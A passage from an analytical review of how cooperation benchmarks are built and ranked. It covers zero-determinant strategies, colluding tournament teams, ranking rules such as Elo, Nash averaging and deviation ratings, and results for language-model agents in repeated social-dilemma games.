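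Wang and Li (2024), in *Dominant strategy in repeated games on networks*, look for strategies that block both routes in populations where each agent plays only its neighbors. They require a strategy to keep exploiting a co-player that doesn't retaliate, so that unconditional cooperators can't drift in. The strategy must also limit how often it cooperates after a defection. With the standard payoffs and the least favorable network, a strategy that never cooperates right after being exploited must return to cooperation after mutual defection less than two thirds of the time. Win-Stay Lose-Shift exceeds this limit because it always returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

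Wang and Li acknowledge that a population can drift even from these strategies to more tolerant ones, which defectors can then invade. They also find that keeping some defectors in the population from the start helps prevent this, because the defectors eliminate overly tolerant strategies before those strategies can spread.

Some researchers avoid the problem of neutral newcomers by penalizing complexity. Tit for Tat needs two internal states but uses only one against a copy of itself. An unconditional cooperator needs one state and earns the same, so even a tiny penalty per state favors it. Always defect can't be simplified because it already has only one state. *In Defense of DEFECT or Cooperation does not Justify the Solution Concept* concludes that always defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy when players prefer the simpler of two machines that earn the same.

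Tat for Tit is the main rival under such assumptions because it uses both of its states even against a copy of itself. Binmore and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, find that a population made up only of Tat for Tit is viable under a modified definition of stability. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, uses replicator dynamics with a small payoff penalty for each state. Always defect is the only single strategy that can withstand every sufficiently small intrusion, but the size of intrusion it can withstand shrinks toward zero as players become more patient and the penalty falls. Tat for Tit can also survive if certain other strategies are already present in small numbers. The result that no strategy is safe therefore applies to a game with no penalty for complexity.

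### Winning every match and dying out

An agent can beat every opponent it meets and still die out. The clearest examples are the zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. These rules, which appeared in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, tie the two players' scores together whatever the co-player does. Some are extortionate, and *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes Press and Dyson as saying that these enforce "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards".

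An extortionate strategy makes sure that its gain above the mutual-defection payoff is χ times the co-player's gain:

$$u_{own} - P = \chi\,(u_{other} - P), \qquad \chi > 1$$

With χ = 3 and the standard payoffs, one extortion strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the co-player, and never after mutual defection. The co-player does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. If the co-player always defects, it earns only 1.

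The table gives the row player's points per round in very long matches without mistakes.

| | Against the extortioner | Against Always cooperate | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The extortioner never scores less than its co-player, but two extortioners earn only 1 point each per round. Among unconditional cooperators, it spreads until it makes up 4/9 of the population, when it meets other extortioners too often to spread further. Among Tit for Tat players, it dies out from any starting mix. Tit for Tat equalizes the two players' scores, while the extortioner keeps its own score higher unless both defect, so the two end up in mutual defection. Tit for Tat players earn 3 points per round from each other, so they outscore the extortioners.

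*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows the same weakness in another zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the co-player's score at 2 points a round. This strategy beats Win-Stay Lose-Shift by 2.45 to 2 in every long match. But two copies of it earn only 2 each, while two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players earn 3 each. Under replicator dynamics, Win-Stay Lose-Shift drives it to extinction from every starting mix. Adami and Hintze confirmed this in simulations of 1,024 agents that also included chance and finite matches.

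In their next experiment, Adami and Hintze matched the same zero-determinant strategy against a generous, partly random cooperator. The zero-determinant strategy earns 2.125 points against the cooperator, slightly more than the 2.11 that cooperators earn against each other, so it wins if those are the only two strategies. Adami and Hintze then started a population with only the zero-determinant strategy and let its probabilities mutate, which introduced new strategies. Over about 500 generations, the population evolved into the cooperator that the zero-determinant strategy beats head-to-head. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are no longer zero-determinant, and the original does badly against many of them.

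Zero-determinant strategies do better if their players can recognize one another. Adami and Hintze give these players a tag, so that they cooperate with each other and use their usual strategy against everyone else. They can then defeat unconditional defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to imitate the tag.

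A zero-determinant strategy can also be generous rather than extortionate, accepting the larger share of any loss when the pair falls short of mutual cooperation. A generous strategy can't win a match, but it does well with copies of itself. Stewart and Plotkin argue that generous strategies succeed in evolving populations where extortionate ones fail. In *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), they call a resident strategy robust against a newcomer if selection doesn't help the newcomer replace it. This means that in a population of N agents, the newcomer's chance of taking over is at most 1/N, the chance it would have by luck alone.

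This kind of robustness is limited. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) describes simulations that start with three different zero-determinant strategies and let them mutate. Strategies outside the zero-determinant family eventually replaced all three. A conditional defector that recognizes its own kind also easily outcompetes one of Stewart and Plotkin's robust strategies. It uses more than one round of memory to do this, so the paper's simulations could not have produced it.

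Results are more mixed in tournaments without reproduction. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's field, a generous zero-determinant strategy won, but zero-determinant strategies as a group were spread across the ranking.

### Reporting a result after selection

The final shares in an evolving population can't be interpreted without knowing the starting mix. Simulations commonly start from equal shares, but they take little enough computing time to try other mixes too. Reporting the fraction of starting mixes that leads to each outcome would be more informative. With ten-round matches, Tit for Tat prevails from 94% of starting mixes against Always defect and from 41% against Tat for Tit. These percentages treat every starting mix as equally likely, so someone who knows which agents are already in use should weight the mixes accordingly.

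Researchers should also report how new strategies enter the population, including the mutation rate and which strategies mutation can produce, because either could reverse the outcome. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that most earlier studies allow no mutation or assume it is vanishingly rare, and that few examine how the mutation rate affects the result. It finds that mutation can promote cooperation in the infinitely repeated game.

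The number of generations matters because a population can look settled when it isn't. If Tit for Tat starts as 6% of a population of defectors and matches last ten rounds, its share is only 6.6% after 20 generations. It will still take over, because 6% is just above the threshold of 1/17 (about 5.9%). The amount of change per generation also depends on the absolute size of the payoffs. Adding 90 points to every match score would leave the threshold the same, but if Tit for Tat started at 10%, its share would change only about a tenth as much in the first generation. Axelrod notes that his ecological simulation is the only place in his book where the absolute size of the payoffs matters in this way.

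Numerical precision can also affect the result. Binmore recalls that he and two colleagues ran half a million simulations of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. They found that ten decimal places were not accurate enough and had to use fifteen. Near the boundary between two basins, a rounding error can push the population from one into the other, just as a mutation can.

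## How the ranking rule changes the result

Even with a fixed pool, tournament organizers must choose how to turn the match-up table into a ranking. Axelrod added up points, and most later tournaments have done the same. Sports leagues and elections use other rules, and some of these produce a different winner from the same matches.

### Five rules, five winners

The table below applies five rules to the scores from Axelrod's first tournament. The two-stage result comes from Rapoport and colleagues. The last column and the other new winners were calculated for this report from the 15-by-15 table they print.

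| Ranking rule | Winner | Tit for Tat's place |
|---|---|---|
| Most points in total | Tit for Tat | 1st |
| Most matches won | Joss | 15th |
| Highest score in its worst match | Shubik | 5th |
| Most wins over all two-stage tournaments | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 3rd |
| Most head-to-head comparisons won | Stein and Rapoport | tied for 4th |

The last rule compares two programs opponent by opponent, and the one that scored higher against more of the 15 opponents wins the comparison. Stein and Rapoport's program came sixth on points but wins all 14 of its comparisons.

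### Points against wins

Tit for Tat can't win a match, because it never defects more often than its co-player. It drew seven of its 14 matches against other programs and lost the other seven by a total of only 29 points.

Joss won 12 matches, drew two and lost none, but it averaged only 304 points and came twelfth. (Rapoport and colleagues credit the 12 wins to another program, Feld, but Feld won only ten by the scores they print.) Joss plays like Tit for Tat except that it defects about one time in ten after its co-player cooperates. Against Tit for Tat, these defections led to so much retaliation that Joss won with only 230 points to Tit for Tat's 225, when steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

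In this tournament, the rankings by points and by wins are practically unrelated (correlation −0.10). Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 among the 223 entries in a 2004 tournament, which means that programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

One criticism of ranking by total points is that it's an odd way to choose a winner, since soccer leagues don't rank teams by goals scored. I don't find the comparison convincing, because a goal for one soccer team is a goal against the other, while two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can both do well or both do badly. Ranking by matches won ignores this difference. It also favors defection in any pool, because Always defect never earns less than its co-player in a round and so can't lose a match.

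The two-stage format still ranks programs by points but changes the opponents partway through. Tit for Tat wins about a quarter of the finals it reaches, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins nearly three quarters, usually by a few points.

Ranking by points also has a weakness, because the result depends on the payoff values. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. They suspect that Tit for Tat would lose the first tournament if T were 200 and S were −200, but they didn't test this.

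### Counting an opponent twice

Adding up points also makes the result depend on how many copies of each opponent the pool contains. As noted earlier, entering Random twice would have cost Tit for Tat the first tournament. Each program would have played one more match against it:

| Program | Original total | Second match against Random | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 573 | 8,080 |
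| Tit for Tat | 7,568 | 441 | 8,009 |

The second Random gives no new information about either program.

Duplicate strategies can get into a pool unnoticed. Glynatsi and Knight discovered only after collecting their data that two of their 195 strategies, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, were identical. They also report that Slow Tit for Two Tats is identical to Tit for Two Tats. Those two took third and fourth place in their full list of noisy tournaments.

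Closely related models can have the same effect as exact copies, and a pool of language models may contain many of them. One company may have several versions of a model in the pool, and the same model may appear with several different prompts. If related models cooperate more easily with one another, each new version raises the scores of the others.

Suppose one developer's models all play Tit for Tat and another's all play Tat for Tit, the variant of Win-Stay Lose-Shift that opens with a defection. In ten-round matches, each strategy scores more against itself than against the other. If each developer enters five versions, and every version plays all the others and a copy of itself, Tat for Tit averages 25.5 points a match and Tit for Tat averages 24.0. If the first developer enters three more versions, Tit for Tat takes the lead with 25.4 points to 24.9, although no model has improved.

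### The Southampton teams

Entrants could submit more than one program to a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that a group from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs and took the top three places. Many of the group's other programs finished at the bottom.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) describe their team of programs in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Tournament*. Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to the others. When a helper recognized the team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the helper nothing. Helpers defected against everyone outside the team, which lowered the scores of the leader's rivals.

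If noise corrupts 10% of moves and each program opens with a plain three-move signal, two teammates recognize each other only 53% of the time. Rogers and colleagues used error-correcting codes from communications engineering to address this. These codes add redundant moves so that a program can still read the signal after a few errors. A 15-move signal that tolerates three errors raised the recognition rate to 89%.

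In a test of this version with 18 other strategies and 10% noise, the leader played Tit for Tat against outsiders, and the field also included an ordinary Tit for Tat. With four helpers, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for the ordinary Tit for Tat. The five team members took the top five places.

The university announcement *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004) quotes a team member as saying that their solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". The next year's results show that this is little evidence of how good the leader's own strategy was. The Southampton leader again used Tit for Tat against outsiders and won the noisy tournament with 19 helpers. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports that the ordinary Tit for Tat came 33rd of 165.

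Averaging over the whole team reverses the result. The winning leader scored 433.8 points a match, but the average for the leader and its helpers was 379.9. All nine of Au and Nau's versions of DBS scored higher than that average, and the best came third with 408.0. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006), Au removed helpers from each of the tournament's three teams and recalculated the scores. DBS took first place once nine helpers had been removed from each team.

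When Au also removed 18 of the 20 programs he had entered, most of the other programs' scores fell. His programs had cooperated well with many others, and there were enough of them to raise those scores. They didn't use secret signals or sacrifice their own scores to help a leader.

Teams can also change how programs outside the team rank against each other. In 2004, Grim finished fourth with 100,611 points, just ahead of Omega TFT with 100,604. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, attribute Grim's high place to the many Southampton programs that defected against outsiders. Grim defects permanently after an opponent's first defection, while Omega TFT loses points by trying to restore cooperation. Slany and Kienreich wrote Omega TFT, so they aren't neutral, but their explanation fits how the two programs work.

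They had also tried to enter a team with more than 10,000 clones, but the organizers admitted only one of the clones. They estimate that with 100 more helpers, their leader would have beaten Southampton's by about 196,000 points to 137,000.

Banning teams isn't a complete solution. Slany and Kienreich argue that no general procedure can determine whether a set of programs is colluding. In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per person, they suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner, because both kept cooperating with it while it defected. But the two programs did the same with Omega TFT, which had no arrangement with them. If organizers can't reliably keep copies and teams out, they can look for a ranking rule that copies don't affect.

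### Elo ratings

Many competitions use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The system gives each player a number r and predicts that player i will beat player j with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. This method assumes that skill lies on a single scale, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more reliably.

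*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding a copy of one agent changes the Elo ranking. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. All three get the same Elo rating, which is reasonable. If someone enters a second copy of C, B has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that usually beat it. A calculation for this report puts B's new rating about 180 points above A's. Elo then predicts that B will win 74% of its matches against A, although A wins about 99% of them.

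Elo is also a poor fit for cooperation games. Elo ratings are calculated from match results, and if the agent with the higher score is counted as the winner, Elo has the same bias toward defection as counting wins.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which sets the opponents' weights from the match-up table itself. The method first converts each win probability to log odds:

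$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

It then imagines a game in which each of two players picks an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and receives the log odds of its pick beating the other's. In equilibrium, both choose a mixture p* that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against this mixture:

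$$r_i = \sum_j p^*_j A_{ij}$$

This is a weighted sum like S(a), but the designer doesn't choose the weights. In the example with A, B and C, each gets a weight of one third. Adding a second C gives the two copies one sixth each and leaves all the ratings at zero.

Agents outside the equilibrium mixture get zero weight, so most of the data may not count. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first, which they take as a sign that the collection has too many games that suit current agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), by Marc Lanctot and colleagues, objects that the method can end up evaluating agents on only a few tasks even when results for many more are available.

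Small changes in the data can also cause large changes in the weights. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents tie at zero until one number in the table passes a threshold. One agent's rating then drops straight to about −1.5.

The main limitation of Nash averaging for cooperation benchmarks is that it applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Using it on the Prisoner's Dilemma would mean replacing each pair of scores with the difference between them. In Axelrod's first tournament, Joss would then get the highest possible rating, because no opponent outscored it in their match, and Tit for Tat would rank below it.

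### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend the idea to games with any number of players and any payoffs. Imagine a coordinator who draws a pair of strategies at random, with probability σ(j,k) for the pair j and k, and assigns one to each player. The rating of strategy i is the average amount that a player would gain by always using i instead of the assigned strategy:

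$$r_i = \sum_{j,k}\sigma(j,k)\,[u(i,k)-u(j,k)]$$

If no rating is above zero, nobody gains by ignoring the coordinator, and σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. There are usually many such equilibria, so the method selects one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, which makes switching as unattractive as possible. It then fixes the ratings that have reached this limit and repeats the step for the rest. Each step is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

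Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the other ratings. The copy offers the same gain as the original, and splitting probability between them doesn't change what anyone can gain by switching. Marris and colleagues also prove that a strategy that does at least as well as another against every opponent never gets a lower rating.

In a test on a 2024 set of language-model results covering 18 tasks, the method ranked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet joint first, each strong on a different task. A tie makes sense because choosing a single winner would require deciding which tasks matter more.

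In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tie in the ratings can hide what people want to know. For example, a pool might contain Tit for Tat and Always defect, with ten-round matches. If the coordinator assigns Tit for Tat to both players, a player who switches to Always defect loses 16 points. If it assigns Always defect to both, a player who switches to Tit for Tat loses 1 point. The method makes the two average losses equal by giving the first pair a probability of 1/17 and the second 16/17. Both strategies then get a rating of −16/17.

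Tit for Tat and the defector get the same deviation rating however many copies of each are in the pool, and in matches of any fixed length above two rounds. But two Tit for Tat players earn 30 points each when they meet, while two defectors earn 10 each. Marris and colleagues argue that equilibria in which players lose more by switching strategies tend to have higher payoffs, but the one selected here averages only 11.2 points per player. The rating measures how much a player loses by departing from an equilibrium, not how much good an agent does for itself or others, so it's useful that Tewolde and colleagues also report average payoffs.

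### Voting rules

Another approach treats each opponent or task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, so scores from different games don't need a common scale. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks agents by the number of head-to-head comparisons they win minus the number they lose. The last row of the table of five winners uses this rule.

Under Copeland's rule, adding a copy of a candidate can change the result. If most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all three tie. Adding a copy of C gives B a second win and A a second loss, so B comes first.

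Maximal lotteries fix this by choosing a random mixture of agents that no single agent can beat by a majority on average. They apply the equilibrium idea from Nash averaging to vote margins. In the A, B and C example, the copies of C share its one-third probability and B gains nothing. If one agent wins every comparison, it gets all the probability, so Stein and Rapoport's program also wins Axelrod's first tournament under this rule.

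Voting rules ignore the size of each difference in score. Stein and Rapoport's program scored higher than Tideman and Chieruzzi's against five opponents, lower against three and the same against seven, so it wins the vote between them. But its five leads totaled 90 points, one of them a single point, while its three deficits totaled 431, including 401 against Downing.

### When copies should count

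Under these voting rules, adding a copy of an opponent still adds a vote. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* defends this for tasks, arguing that a method that ignores repeated tasks cannot give important ones more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept a similar criticism of their own method, that it "removes control from the user", who may have good reason to prefer different weights.

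I think the objection is right when the number of copies of a co-player in the pool reflects how often an agent will meet it. If half the agents in a marketplace run on the same model, a new agent that works badly with that model will have trouble in half its dealings. A rating that counts the model only once would not reflect this. If two in every sixteen co-players an agent will meet behave like Random, the pool with two Randoms is the better test, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program should rank first.

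But the number of copies in a benchmark often has little to do with how often an agent will meet that co-player in use. Southampton had 60 programs because of a rule about entries, and EasyGo appeared under two names because of an oversight. Marris and colleagues make a similar point about public leaderboards where anyone can submit any number of prompts, because the people who do so may not be typical users. In these cases, it makes sense to merge the copies and then weight each distinct co-player by how often the agent is likely to meet it. When nobody knows this, a rule that ignores copies at least prevents developers from gaining by submitting more of them.

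In *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, Li, Hingston and Kendall suggest judging strategies over many pools drawn at random from a representative set. This reduces the influence of any one pool, but a strategy that appears twice in the set will still be drawn about twice as often as one that appears once.

Merging copies also requires deciding what counts as a copy. A match-up table can only distinguish two agents if they get different results against at least one opponent in the pool. Tit for Tat and Grim, for example, look identical when the only opponents are unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors.

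## What language-model agents do when their co-players change

Anyone can read the rule for Tit for Tat and work out how it will score against another program. A language model has no short rule to read, so researchers have to estimate its scores by having it play. They have used very different co-players, including other models, copies of the same model and 240 classical programs. Some differences between models hold when the co-players change, but several rankings don't.

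### Six models in every combination

CoopEval compares six models in every possible match-up, with three repeats of each. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. They prompted every model to maximize its own points, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less, so each has an incentive to slightly undercut the other. In the Trust Game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to share the returns. In the Public Goods Game, three players choose whether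 to pay into a pot that grows by half before they divide it equally.

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its moves in three of the games and about a fifth in the Public Goods Game.

Tewolde and colleagues then tried four mechanisms that can give players a reason to cooperate. With repetition, the same players meet round after round. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner has done recently. Mediation lets players delegate their move to a third party, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has delegated. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on how each one plays. In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under any of the four.

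The table shows the average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not available |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not available |
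| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares. With no mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, so the others lose the co-player they had been exploiting. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate reliably with one another take over the population.

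The same matches can therefore support a cooperation score of 0.587 or 0.992 in repeated play. The lower score suits an agent that will meet all six models equally often. The higher score describes a market that began with equal shares of each model and in which users have since switched to whichever earned the most. A different starting mix could produce a different result, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism.

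Selection can also reorder the models. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score in the equal mix and the second-worst after selection. Only the weights changed, so its early rank must have depended on matches that included models that later died out. The same happened to Harrington's program in Axelrod's simulation. The reversal comes from one game under one mechanism, though. Over all four games with contracts, Qwen3-30B dropped only from fourth to fifth, trading places with Claude. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that lowers its score less once the occasional defectors have become rare.

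The version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138 with contracts in the equal mix, more than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. In all four games, no outcome has a higher total than full cooperation, and contract payments only move points between players, so its co-players must have averaged less than 1. After selection its score fell to 0.999, mainly because it no longer had weaker players to profit from.

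### When partners rotate

Payoffs fall sharply when partners change every round, and the order of the models nearly reverses.

| Model | Repetition, equal mix | Repetition, after selection | Reputation, partner's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.650 | 0.912 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.627 | 0.972 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.810 | 0.375 |
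| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.399 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.643 | 0.344 |

(The population average of 0.992 after selection is higher than any single model's score because different models win in different games, and each game's average counts mainly its own winners.)

The ranking hardly changes between the first two columns. Between the first and last, the newly calculated rank correlation is −0.71, where −1 would be a complete reversal. This is only suggestive, because there are six models and the scores in those two columns have margins of error of about 0.12 to 0.18. But it would be risky to choose an agent for a marketplace full of strangers because it did well with a fixed partner.

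The models' opening moves may explain this. In the first round with rotating partners, the models other than Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. An agent that opens by cooperating loses points to such co-players and may not meet them again soon enough to win the points back.

The models also made poor use of the records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. A simple record doesn't show whether a player defected to exploit someone or to punish an exploiter, so this kind of retaliation can spread. The longer records lowered payoffs, even though they should help with that problem.

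In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have become clutter and that the models had no agreed norm for judging one another's records. Tewolde calls the comparison of mechanisms "a starting point rather than a verdict", because each mechanism could work differently if it were designed another way. The move from repetition to reputation changes who players are paired with and what information they see, so rotation alone may not account for the whole drop.

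### Strategies written in advance

In another group of studies, models write strategies that then play without them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Richard Willis and three colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into code, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

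Selection then acts on populations of 12 agents. Each agent has one of the three attitudes and draws a random strategy of that type for every match. At each step, one agent is copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a random agent. The process stops when all 12 agents have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, the aggressive agents' chance of taking over would equal their starting share of the population.

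Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models. An August follow-up, Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026), covered models from four Chinese laboratories. The table combines both studies' results from the most direct of three prompts. The second column shows how often a model's cooperative strategies cooperate with its aggressive ones. The remaining columns show how often the aggressive agents took over, first when the population started with four agents of each attitude and then when it started with eight aggressive agents out of 12. In the noisy runs, 10% of moves flip.

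| Model | Cooperation with aggressive strategies | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
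| Qwen3-Max | 0.1% | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33% | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| *If attitude made no difference* | | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Each model's cooperative strategies cooperate with one another in 99% to 100% of moves, so a pool of cooperative strategies alone would make the eight models look identical. Against aggressive strategies, their cooperation rates range from 0.1% to 63%.

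Qwen3-Max's figure of 0.1% is one cooperative move in a match of 1,000 rounds, the same number Tit for Tat or Grim would make against an unconditional defector. Its aggressive strategies never cooperate. Qwen3-Max therefore has the fewest aggressive takeovers of the eight models from an equal start without noise, but it has the most from either start when there is noise.

Noise raises the share of aggressive takeovers from an equal start by 12 to 43 percentage points. Without noise, no two models differ by more than 13 points. Some of the increase may come from a change in strategies rather than from flipped moves, because the August study used a separate set of strategies written with noise in mind.

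The starting mix also has a large effect, but part of that effect is automatic. Takeover rates in the last column range from 52% to 77%, and aggressive strategies would be expected to take over 67% of the time by chance, given their starting numbers. Only three of the eight models, DeepSeek, Qwen3-Max and GLM, exceed that rate.

The prompt matters about as much as the model. With an initial aggressive majority and no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of aggressive takeovers is 12% under the direct prompt. It rises to 32% when the prompt presents the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and to 59% when the model criticizes and rewrites its own strategies. The eight models in the table differ by only 33 percentage points in the same condition.

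Zúñiga Bolívar's main finding in May was a persistent "cooperative bias". In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, an equal start without noise led to a cooperative takeover more often than to either alternative. With the Chinese models, this happened in only six of 12. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model translate a tenth of the strategies into code, that count rose to nine. The count is sensitive to such changes because the cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically, so which of them wins is close to random. The aggressive share is more useful, and it changed by at most 4 points in the direct-prompt runs.

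That check was worthwhile because in the May study each company's own model translated its strategies, so the results mixed a model's strategic tendencies with its coding ability. The original experiment did not have this flaw, since Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o for every translation, although *Not a Monolith* says it did.

Writing strategies in advance lets researchers inspect the code and run thousands of matches with little compute. But the models are instructed to be aggressive or cooperative, so the results don't show which attitude they would adopt without that instruction. In the two 2026 studies, each population also contains only one model's strategies, so Qwen3-Max's 1% and DeepSeek's 9% come from different pools, and nobody knows what would happen if the two models' strategies met.

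Willis and colleagues also tested agents against an outside pool of 11 strategies written by people. The aggressive agents did poorly, but the researchers caution that aggressive strategies "may perform better against a different set of opponents". According to Zúñiga Bolívar, a later study by Willis's group used hundreds of agents and a different selection process, and found that newer models made outcomes worse.

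### Groups of six and populations of thirty

In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues found that the model favored by selection depends on population size. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a shared pool. Each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and an equal split of the target is 20 units each. If the group falls short, there is a probability p that a catastrophe wipes out whatever the players have kept.

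Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units in every round and reached the target. Copies of Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so they reached the target in only 2% of games.

A single Qwen player often causes a group with five Gemini players to fail. These groups reached the target in 11 of 30 games. If Qwen skips its last payment, the group ends with 118 units, 2 short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 do better with a Qwen player because they pay more than they need to. Grok's extra payments were wasted in all-Grok groups, but one Grok player enabled five Qwen players to succeed in most games.

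Within a group, whoever pays less always earns at least as much as the others, because everyone faces the same catastrophe. Suppose p is 0.9 and one Qwen player's missed payment always makes the group fail. Qwen then has a 10% chance of keeping 22 units, for an average of 2.2, and each Gemini player has the same chance of keeping 20, for an average of 2.0. If these six agents are the whole population, selection favors Qwen, even though all six would have kept 20 units if Qwen had made its last payment.

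In a larger population with randomly drawn groups, some Gemini players are in groups without Qwen and keep their 20 units. The table gives the averages for a population with one Qwen agent, under the same assumptions.

| Agents in the population | Average for a Gemini agent | Average for the Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 2.2 |

Huynh and colleagues used measured payoffs for every mix of models and got a similar result. In a population of six, selection gave Qwen the most weight. At p = 0.9, agents reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favored Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with the switch from Qwen to Gemini coming at seven or eight agents. At p = 0.1, selection favored Qwen in both populations.

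These winners stay the same when the researchers resample the games or strengthen selection, but they change when selection is weak or when the researchers remove one of the five candidate models. A model that doesn't win can still affect which one does, as in Axelrod's first tournament.

The study also included 1,000 games in which one model played with five scripted partners. The models adjusted to their partners, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. They played perfectly in 186 games, and in all of those the best choice was the equal split. When every partner contributed nothing, so that the target was out of reach, Qwen still contributed about 30 units on average, 12 of them after failure was certain.

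### Classical programs as opponents

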